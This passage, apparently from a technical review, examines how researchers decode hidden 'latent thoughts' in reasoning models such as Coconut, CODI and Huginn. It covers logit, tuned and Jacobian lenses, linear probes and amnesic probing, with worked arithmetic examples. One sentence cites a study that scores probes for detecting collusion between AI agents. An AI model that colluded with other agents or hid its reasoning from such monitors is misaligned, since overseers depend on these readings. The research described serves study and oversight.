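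For correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, the search found the reference solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised the rate to 65%, and letting operands come from the question instead of the readouts raised it to 93%. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers allowed, but only 8% to 17% without them. Their thoughts mostly contain intermediate results, and the lens doesn't find the operands that produced them. The often-quoted range of 65% to 93% allows operands from the question, so it doesn't show how often the vectors contain a full calculation.

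To estimate how often the search succeeds by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran it for five solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. It found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when numbers from the question were allowed, so a top-ten list does not match just any solution.

However, this comparison somewhat favors the lens. The search doesn't require numbers from the question to appear in the readouts. The right solution uses those numbers, while a solution from another problem usually has more operands that must appear in the readouts. A stricter control would use the question's own numbers in the wrong calculations, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 for the Carmen problem.

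Such a control would probably matter, because the search still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of the cases where the models answered incorrectly. In one problem, Bailey receives an allowance of $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. The search still counts the correct solution as found, because 40 and 100 are both in the readouts and 60 ranks sixth at the answer position. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that in such cases an incorrect solution appears more strongly in the readouts than the correct one.

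The search can also miss solutions that the readouts contain. In a problem about crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut's readouts contain 36, 46, 40 and 122 but not 76, which is consistent with the model adding all three numbers at once. Because no list of reference solutions can cover every such shortcut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their results as a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. The results are a lower bound only if few of the matches are accidental, and their baseline measures only one kind of accidental match.

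Success also falls as problems get longer. With the question's numbers allowed, the rate drops from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones for Coconut with GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% for CODI with GPT-2. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the search has to find more values in a longer solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think the models also have trouble maintaining longer solutions.

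Liang and Pan's experiment shows that the lens can find individual values without recovering the whole solution. Their model starts with one number and repeatedly multiplies by the next input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, it gets 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. With two or three rounds of this calculation, the lens finds the intermediate values in the latent positions. With four or more, it reliably finds only the last value, or sometimes the last two, and a trained probe does no better.

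The earlier values may be missing because the model doesn't need them. If one of the inputs is 25, for example, the next result is 1 when the previous value was even and 26 when it was odd, so nothing else about the previous value matters. Liang and Pan argue that this loss of information lets the model compress the early part of the chain. With a prime number in place of 50, much less information is lost, and the model's accuracy drops while its intermediate values become harder to decode or disappear. A missing value can therefore mean that the lens failed, that the model used a shorter calculation, or that the model couldn't do the calculation.

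### Editing the question to check a decoded step

Unlike backtracking, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward chaining doesn't need a known solution, so it can also look for the calculation behind a wrong answer. It treats the highest-ranked integer in each vector's readout as the result of a step, and lists the ways to produce that integer from two or three available numbers. These numbers can come from the question, earlier results or the readout of a nearby earlier vector.

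To choose between the candidates, the method tests each one three times by changing a number in the question and running the model again. If the candidate is right, the readout at the same position should change to the new result. Forward chaining then starts from the step that gives the model's answer and works backward, collecting the steps the answer depends on.

In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. The third vector of CODI with Llama reads 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The edits distinguish the two:

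| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Readout | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 | 17 | 390 | 390 |
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 410 | 410 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 400 | 380 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 780 | 780 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 367 | 370 |

The readout follows 22 − 5 every time. But the wrong candidate also passes when 22 becomes 23, so it would be accepted if a step needed only one success. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that, for correct answers from Coconut with GPT-2, forward chaining verified a complete solution in 93% of cases when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass at least two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower.

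Coconut's rates were up to 49 points lower with Llama than with GPT-2, while CODI's differed by at most 8 points between the two base models. All these figures come from 460 of the 1,319 test problems, because the method requires each number in a problem to be a single token and to appear only once.

Editing the question and decoding again is a better check than a single readout. If the 17 were a stray token, it would be unlikely to become 16 when 22 − 5 is changed to 22 − 6. A change to 16 shows that the vector contains something that varies with the result of the subtraction.

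But even a verified step may not affect the answer. Changing the question changes both the thought and the answer. Suppose a model computes 22 − 5 in a latent thought and also computes it separately, at another position, to get the answer. Both results would change with the question, so the step would pass every test even if the model never used the result in the thought. DLR-SFT, the visual reasoner that answers from the question even though its thoughts contain over half of the steps, might well pass. Patching avoids this problem because it keeps the question the same.

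In the medal problem, when the 5 becomes 6, the third vector correctly decodes to 16, which should lead to 22 + 16 = 38 and an answer of 380. The model answers 400 instead. It may have added wrong, since the fifth vector decodes to 40. The 16 still passes its test, because forward chaining checks only whether each readout changes as predicted, not whether the model's new answer follows from the step.

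The values also appear out of order. With the original question, the highest-ranked integer in the second vector is 39, one position before the 17 needed to calculate it. Forward chaining cannot produce 39 at that point, so it skips the second vector and uses the 39 that appears again in the fifth. The result looks like a calculation from 17 to 39 to 390, but the model may have worked out the total while still reading the question. Cywiński and colleagues found signs of this in their own CODI model, which could partly compute the intermediate results and the final answer at the question's token positions.

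### Two decoders that disagree about the same state

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, does its hidden computation by passing the state at each position through the same four blocks of layers many times before it writes the next token. Two further blocks, called the coda, then prepare the state for the output layer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of decoding Huginn's states into words. The logit lens normalizes a state and applies the output layer directly, while the paper's "coda lens" sends the state through the two coda blocks first.

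They gave Huginn simple arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and let it run the loop 16 times. For one problem, the two lenses gave these top-five lists for the same states on the last pass:

| Where the state comes from | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First block of the loop | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth block of the loop | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

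The pattern holds across 100 problems. After the fourth block, nearly all of the coda lens's top tokens are numbers or minus signs, while almost none of the logit lens's are. After the first two blocks, a large share of the logit lens's top tokens are numbers, while virtually none of the coda lens's are. A researcher who looked only at the logit lens's output after the fourth block would conclude that the state has nothing to do with arithmetic.

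Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth block's output is unusual because it feeds both the next pass and the coda. In their comparison, the coda lens has an advantage after the fourth block, because the model itself sends that block's output to the coda when it stops looping. The lens has no such advantage after the first block, because the coda never receives those states in normal operation. They recommend checking at each layer whether a lens works.

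The coda lens also does more than read the state, because its two blocks are transformer layers that can calculate and use attention to bring in information from other positions. A number that appears only after they run may not have been in the original state. The logit lens can't bring in information from elsewhere, so its hits are easier to attribute to the state, but it misses anything in a form the output layer can't read.

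Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning in the blocks where each lens worked best. They chose 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, a model working in steps should rank the 6 highly first and the 7 later. Instead, both numbers rose quickly through the rankings during the first few passes, with the final answer generally ahead. In most problems the two swapped ranks around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues say this could mean that the model reconsiders the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they left the question for later work.

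They found little evidence of latent step-by-step reasoning, though they say it may exist in a form their tools can't detect. Huginn's low accuracy suggests there may have been little to find. The model solved only 19% of the simple arithmetic problems. On GSM8k, without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, then stopped improving. With written reasoning, it scored between 25% and 38%, depending on how strictly the scoring matched the answer format.

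## Trained readouts: tuned lens, linear probes and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens misses a value when the state holds it in a form the output layer can't decode. A trained readout puts a learned map between the state and the words. It can recover some of these values, but what it recovers depends on what the map learned to do. A tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, and a linear probe learns to predict labels that the researcher supplies. A Jacobian lens averages measurements of how small changes to a state affect the model's later output.

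### The tuned lens

Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). For each layer $\ell$ it has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which adjust the hidden state $h$ before the ordinary logit lens reads it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

To fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, the researcher runs the model on text and compares the lens's probabilities $q$ with the model's final-layer probabilities $p$. Training minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, which is zero when the two distributions match. Training needs no labels because the target is the model's own output. If the lens decodes a word from a state, that state predicts that the model will output the word.

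This target can make the lens misleading in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a model is computing (3 + 5) × 2 and a middle layer holds the 8. In the training data, suppose states holding an 8 lead to an output of "16" in 70% of cases and "24" in the rest, and the map can't distinguish the two cases. The lens then minimizes average divergence by giving "16" a probability of 0.7, "24" 0.3 and "8" zero. Its top answer for the layer holding the 8 is therefore "16", and someone reading it might conclude that the model had already multiplied by 2.

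*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output and was less useful than the plain logit lens for following a computation. The paper promotes a lens of its own, but the tuned lens's training target gives good reason to expect the same result.

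Latent thoughts add another difficulty because training never scored the words that the output layer would produce from them. If a researcher fits the lens on text, it is then applied to vectors unlike those it was fitted on. If the researcher fits it on latent thoughts instead, it learns to match output-layer predictions that may mean little.

In 2026, an independent researcher ran a series of small, informal experiments on a public CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, comparing a lens fitted on text with lenses fitted on latent thoughts. The text lens, fitted on 500 GSM8k samples, detected final answers more often. One of the latent-thought lenses mostly mirrored the final layer, which the researcher took as a sign of overfitting. From the sixth thought on, it always produced the token that ends the reasoning. It also failed to transfer to activations from outside CODI's latent steps.

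The experiments included the recruitment problem in which Cywiński and colleagues had decoded 8 and 16. The text-fitted lens also decoded a 10 at the first, third and fifth thoughts. The researcher counted this as the final answer, but the correct answer is 24. The 10 could be the model's own wrong answer or a number that the calculation doesn't need, perhaps 3 + 5 + 2. On another problem, whose answer is 360, the tuned lens gave 720 and 350. Across the problems tested, final answers appeared most often at the second and fourth thoughts, and the researcher later suggested that this pattern might depend on the prompt. These results are too limited to assign roles to CODI's individual thoughts.

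### Linear probes

A linear probe uses a hidden state $h$ to predict one property that the researcher chooses in advance. For a number, it computes $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the squared error. For a category, it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, and training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the right category a low probability. Training either version requires hidden states with correct labels. For arithmetic problems, the researcher can calculate the labels from the question.

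A probe can find a value that no single vocabulary token represents, such as 0.5 or 2,100. But it can also fit its training data when the hidden states don't encode the value. A hidden state in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, so a numerical probe trained on 500 examples has more weights than examples and can usually fit even random labels exactly. Probes should therefore be judged only by their accuracy on new problems. All the latent thoughts from one problem should go into either the training set or the test set, since a probe could otherwise recognize a problem it was trained on. If the problems come from templates, some templates should appear only in the test set.

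A probe's test score also needs a baseline. The independent researcher who fitted tuned lenses to CODI trained a probe to tell final answers from intermediate results. The probe responded most strongly at the third and fifth thoughts. But the data contained about four intermediate results for every final answer, so a probe that always chose "intermediate" would have been right about 80% of the time.

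Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter baseline in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task for grammar probes gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could predict them only by memorizing each word's label. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the grammar task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes of the time had low selectivity, so their high accuracy alone was weak evidence that the model represented grammar.

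The same idea works for arithmetic. Suppose a researcher probes for the sum of two digits, in problems where the same pairs of digits recur. For the control task, the researcher assigns each pair a random number from 0 to 18 and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict it.

| Probe | Accuracy on real sums | Accuracy on random numbers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
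| B | 90% | 25% | 65 points |

Probe A is more accurate, but it may have memorized a number for each pair. Probe B's result is better evidence that the sums are easy to recover from the states. The same pairs must appear in both training and test. Otherwise, no probe could predict the random number for a new pair, and every probe would look selective.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the model calculated the sum. Suppose one entry of the hidden state holds the 3 from the question and another holds the 5. A probe with a weight of 1 on each entry outputs 8, even though the state doesn't contain the 8. A linear classifier can also do this if it gives each candidate $k$ the score $k(a+b) - k^2/2$, which is linear in the entries $a$ and $b$ and highest at $k = a+b$. For 3 and 5, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 31.5, 32 and 31.5. Either probe would do badly on the random numbers, so its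 selectivity would be high even though the probe itself does the addition.

Probing for a combination that the problem doesn't need can help show whether the probe is adding the inputs itself. From the same two entries, weights of −1 and 1 give 5 − 3 = 2. If a probe recovers this difference as accurately as the sum, the state may hold only the two inputs. If it can recover only the sum, the model has probably combined the inputs, because the sum alone doesn't determine the difference. Probes with several layers call for even more caution because they can also learn products and other nonlinear combinations.

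Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the value is decodable. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as patching the value or removing it (amnesic probing).

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed their own readout, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which uses a map computed from the model's derivatives. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

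A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the rate at which one number in a final-layer state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. The earlier state, $h_\ell^{(t)}$, is at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final-layer state, $h_L^{(s)}$, is at position $s$, which is either $t$ or a later position. The J-lens averages these tables over positions and prompts, then applies the average to the state before the model's usual output step:

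$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \ge t}{\mathrm{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_L^{(s)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}$$

$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the earlier toy example, rotating the state (2, 1) to (−1, 2) made the logit lens output "16" instead of "8". If the later layers only undo the rotation, their Jacobian is the reverse rotation. Applying it to (−1, 2) gives (2, 1), so the J-lens outputs "8".

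Fitting the lens requires text and access to the model's gradients, but no labels. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, but Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, points out that ten prompts did almost as well in their tests. Using fewer prompts saves a lot of computing, because the number of backward passes grows with the number of prompts times the width of the hidden state. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda replicated several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using a lens fitted on 25 prompts.

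Including later positions matters because a model may retrieve a word at a point where it would make no sense as the next token. In a sentence beginning "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, it may retrieve "basketball" at the name. Similarly, a model doing arithmetic often computes an intermediate result that it needs later but may never write. Nanda interprets Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons as showing that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens.

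Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. At the last position of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the J-lens's ranking first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. They also tested whether decoded concepts affect answers. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. When they swapped the "spider" component of the hidden states for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

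### How causal is an average derivative?

Nanda argues that a derivative suits this job better than regression, which he thinks the tuned lens resembles. Regression predicts what the final state will probably contain when the current state involves basketball, so it picks up everything that tends to accompany basketball or follow from it. A derivative measures what the model would be more likely to output if the current state contained slightly more of the basketball direction. This change is too small to trigger the further computation that a full thought about basketball would cause.

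Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, make this contrast less sharp. They treat the average later state as a function $f$ of the current state and prove that if the current states follow a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares line, so under this condition averaging the derivatives gives the same map as a regression. For example, if $f(h) = h^2$ and $h$ is normally distributed with mean 1, the derivative $2h$ averages to 2, and the least-squares line also has a slope of 2. Nanda's argument about small changes applies to a single derivative, but an average of derivatives can include the effects of later computation.

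Part of the causal advantage remains, because in a transformer the later state also depends on other positions. Suppose the later state equals $h + c$, where $c$ comes from an earlier position and equals $h$ throughout the data. Regressing the later state on $h$ gives a slope of 2, because $c$ rises with $h$ in the data, but the derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because changing $h$ does not change $c$. Yan and colleagues' theorem omits this difference because it treats the later state as a function of $h$ only.

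The average Jacobian can still be wrong about a particular prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that it needn't behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. If an entry of the state raises the score for "8" by 3 per unit in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero. The J-lens would then give that entry no weight in scoring "8", although the entry changes the score in every context. Derivatives also describe only small changes. If a later layer responds to an entry only above a threshold, the derivative below the threshold is zero, but a large increase could change the answer.

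Yan and colleagues found that the error on Qwen3-8B shrinks toward the final layer. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' observation that readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. A few pairs of positions also dominate the average. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of pairs with the strongest effects, the expected intermediate concepts appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. The gain was larger for arithmetic expressions, from 12.8 to 17.4. But this score only counts hits, so a lens that surfaced more concepts, both relevant and irrelevant, would also score higher.

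### Readings that don't match what the model uses

Gurnee and colleagues showed that a J-lens reading can be correct even when a task doesn't depend on it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on short passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. When they swapped the "Spanish" component for the "French" one, the model named French as the language, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results on eight passages followed the same pattern. The model must use some information about the language to write Spanish, but it evidently doesn't use the component that the lens reads.

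The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the readouts. They did appear when the model was asked for them.

Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the components for countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that apply different operations to them, and 76 of 192 exchanges produced the predicted answer. The exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose components were weak even before the exchange. They suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the part of the state that the lens reads, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. An exchange that fails to change an arithmetic answer may therefore have missed the model's own representation of the number.

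Like the logit lens, the J-lens has one direction per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this as a limitation because many concepts take several tokens to express. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits. The model may well have a direction for 22, but the lens can't decode it as "22" because it has no single token for that number.

Much of the direction a probe finds may be irrelevant to the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a simple probe direction for each unspoken intermediate by averaging the states from prompts that implied it and subtracting the average over all the intermediates. They then split each direction into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer 61% of the time,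 compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the J-lens part at its original value, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In his replication with Blank and Bhatia, for example, Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" appeared in Qwen's readouts on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that looked like prose. This suggested that the model had recognized the ambiguity and was working out the context. Subtracting the directions for those tokens made the model worse at identifying the context, which is some evidence that it uses them. But the researchers call the result preliminary, because the tokens might only accompany confusion, and subtracting a direction can damage a model in other ways.

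The most negative result comes from GPT-2, the base of many Coconut and CODI experiments. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model was about to predict. The logit lens ranked it higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. When checked, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly with $J_\ell$ set to the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurements. The J-lens also did worse on the next few tokens, where it should have had an advantage. Refitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

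This doesn't test whether a lens recovers intermediate values, and a lens that finds an unstated 8 might well rank the next token lower. The logit lens is also unusually strong on GPT-2. Still, it isn't safe to assume that the J-lens will improve on the logit lens in a latent model of this size. The experiment also shows that a good score can be misleading. After the author set 99% of the entries in the J-lens matrix to zero, the lens scored best at seven layers, but only nine different tokens ever ranked first across 60 prompts, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces.

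The J-lens applies to filler positions without modification because they are ordinary text positions. Latent thoughts are harder to decode this way. In Coconut, a thought affects the answer partly because the model feeds it back in as the next input, and a Jacobian calculated on ordinary text does not include that path. A lens for latent thoughts probably should include it. Nanda also warns that extensive training in latent reasoning could move a model's representations away from directions that correspond to words.

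Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *J-CoT*, partly avoid this problem. Their model expresses its state as weights on J-lens directions and passes only those weights to the next latent step, so each number passed on has a vocabulary label. But they say the result is not a decoded rationale. The model may use a direction for something other than the usual meaning of the word that labels it.

### Choosing a readout

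It makes sense to start with the logit lens because it needs no fitting. After that, the choice depends largely on whether the researcher knows what to look for. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) compared probes trained on labelled examples of collusion between AI agents with a label-free score built from J-lens directions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.993 and the label-free score 0.921. For arithmetic, where labels are easy to produce, a probe is usually the better way to test for a particular value, and the J-lens is more useful for finding steps nobody thought to label.

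| Readout | What determines the map | Data needed | What a hit means | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's own output layer | None | The output layer would favor this word | Misses values stored in another form |
| Tuned lens | The model's final output | Unlabelled text | The state predicts this output | Shows the likely answer in place of the intermediate value |
| Linear probe | The researcher's labels | Labelled states, with separate test problems | A linear map can recover this value | Memorizes labels or calculates the value itself |
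| Jacobian lens | Average derivatives of later states | Unlabelled text and access to gradients | States like this tend to make the model say this word, now or later | The average may not hold for this prompt |

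## Why a decoded value may play no part in the answer

An accurate, well-controlled readout can still recover a value that has no effect on the answer. For example, toy models A and B both compute (a + b) × c and store the sum a + b in a latent thought. Model A then works out the whole expression from the prompt without using the thought, while Model B multiplies the stored sum by c.

| Situation | Stored value | Model A's answer | Model B's answer |
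|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt gives 3, 5 and 2 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| A researcher changes the 5 in the prompt to 6 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| A researcher changes the stored 8 to 9 and leaves the prompt alone | 9 | 16 | 18 |

With the original prompt, the logit lens decodes an 8 in both models, and a probe for the sum works equally well on both. Editing the question changes the stored value to 9 in both, so decoding again doesn't separate them either. For any prompt, the two models have the same thought and give the same answer, so no analysis of prompts, thoughts and answers can tell them apart. Their answers differ only when a researcher changes the stored value directly.

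### Observing a 9 and setting a 9

Let $S$ be the stored value and $Y$ the answer. Suppose a researcher collects many problems with $c = 2$ and picks out those where the thought holds a 9. The answer to all of them is 18, so in both models

$$P(Y = 18 \mid S = 9,\ c = 2) = 1$$

This is observational dependence: knowing $S$ helps to predict $Y$. In model A it exists only because the prompt determines both. The interventional effect is what happens to $Y$ when the researcher sets $S$ by hand, which causal notation marks with "do":

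$$P(Y = 18 \mid \mathrm{do}(S = 9),\ \text{prompt } 3, 5, 2) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{in model A} \\ 1 & \text{in model B} \end{cases}$$

Readouts measure observational dependence, but the claim that a model uses a value is a claim about the interventional effect.

Even if a model also passes the swap test, it may not use the decoded value. Imagine a third model that stores both the 8 and the 16 in its thought and copies the 16 into the answer. The lens finds the 8, and swapping in another problem's thought changes the answer, so the model does use the thought. But changing the 8 to a 9 leaves the answer the same.

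### How an unused value gets into a thought

Model A recomputes the answer from the prompt. Coconut and CODI could do the same, because they can still attend to the question after the latent thoughts have run. Training puts little pressure on the model to remove the leftover 8, since the loss depends on the text the model writes, and a value that no later layer uses doesn't affect that text.

A model may also hold the same value in two places. Cywiński and colleagues found signs that CODI partly computes intermediate results while it is still reading the question. If the answer draws on an 8 at one of the question's positions, the 8 in the thought is a duplicate, and a researcher who edits it leaves the 8 that the model uses unchanged.

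The value can also be a by-product of training on written solutions. Models trained with Coconut or CODI learn to write "3 + 5 = 8" with the same weights that later produce their latent thoughts. At a latent position right after the question, those weights may still compute the 8 that would have come next in a written solution, whether or not any later computation uses it.

Finally, the decoded value may only correlate with what the state holds. Suppose b equals a + 2 in every test problem, so the sum is always 2a + 2. When a is 3, a probe can produce an 8 from a state that contains only the 3. The model may well use the 3, but it can't be using the 8, because the 8 isn't stored in the state.

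### Values that a readout misses

The opposite error is to conclude that a value plays no part because no readout finds it. Suppose model B stores the sum as an angle, with the numbers from 0 to 19 spaced evenly around a circle, so that the thought contains the sine and cosine of the angle for 8. Later layers can compute with the angle, but a linear probe for the number will do badly because 0 and 19 are neighbors on the circle and 19 apart on the number line. The logit lens may find nothing. Replacing the thought with one from a problem whose sum is 9 still changes the answer from 16 to 18.

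### Grammar that a model encodes and doesn't need

Researchers who probed earlier language models for grammar also could not tell from decoding alone whether a model used what they decoded. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a decodable property from a model's hidden states and measuring how much worse the model performs. They studied BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words.

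They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states. They then multiplied every state $h$ by a projection $P$ chosen so that $WPh = 0$, where $W$ is the matrix of the classifier's weights, so the classifier gives every state the same scores. They trained a new classifier on the altered states, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the original states.

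Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time. The table shows what happened when they altered its final-layer states:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
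| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes recover phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, but removing those boundaries doesn't hurt BERT's word predictions. Removing coarse parts of speech lowers prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions, so the predictions evidently depend on them. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing them means removing 738 directions from states with only 768 entries, and the model fails no matter which 738 are removed. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the predictions, though six cases are too few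 to establish a weak one.

Removing a property may also remove information that is only correlated with it. To check this, the researchers gave BERT the property's correct label as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For most properties, word accuracy recovered, so the loss of the property was enough to explain the drop. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%.

The finding about phrase boundaries is limited because BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to repeat it. When the word was masked, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing phrase starts and ends lowered it by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use the boundaries a little when it has to infer a word. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers, after which they remain in the state but are no longer used.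 The same could happen in a latent model. For example, an 8 that has no effect in the fifth thought may have had an effect in the third.

They also argue that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the property. The clock example shows that this is too strong, because a value can be present in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect. Their method removes only what linear classifiers can find, and in some cases, after they removed the property from one layer, probes recovered it from later layers.

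### Properties that can't help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on tasks where a property was useless, rather than removing the property from a trained model as Elazar and colleagues did. The models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the judgments. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same number of examples with mixed tenses.

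They then probed both sets of models for tense on new sentences, where chance was 50%. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. The gap stayed below three points for all the networks, including in similar tests for singular and plural subjects and objects. The verbs and nouns in the probe's test set hadn't appeared in its training set, so memorized words can't explain the scores.

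Much of the information came from word embeddings that the models had before this training. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, that network's tense score fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense could help. In a latent reasoning model, such information comes from the pretrained language model underneath. GPT-2 and Llama represent a great deal about numbers before anyone trains them to produce latent thoughts.

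In a further experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network without pretraining to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* as noise at a random place in half of the strings. A probe on the network's states still predicted whether a string contained a *c* at well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks while their accuracy on the task held steady, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

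These networks were simpler than transformers, and the noise letter in their tasks couldn't help them, whereas the 8 in (3 + 5) × 2 is useful to any model that works in steps. It is therefore more plausible that a model uses a sum it has computed than that a network uses a noise letter it has retained. So these experiments make a positive probe result weaker evidence of use, but they don't make use unlikely in arithmetic.

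### Coconut's thoughts as a search

The best-known interpretation of latent thoughts concerns the ProsQA puzzles, in which categories form a graph and the model has to find which of two targets the starting point leads to. Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's thoughts as a breadth-first search, which examines all the categories one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on.

To see the search, they ended latent mode after one or two thoughts, had the model write the next reasoning step, and measured the probability that it would name each category first. They computed this by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the category's name. The search frontier is the set of categories at the current distance from the start.

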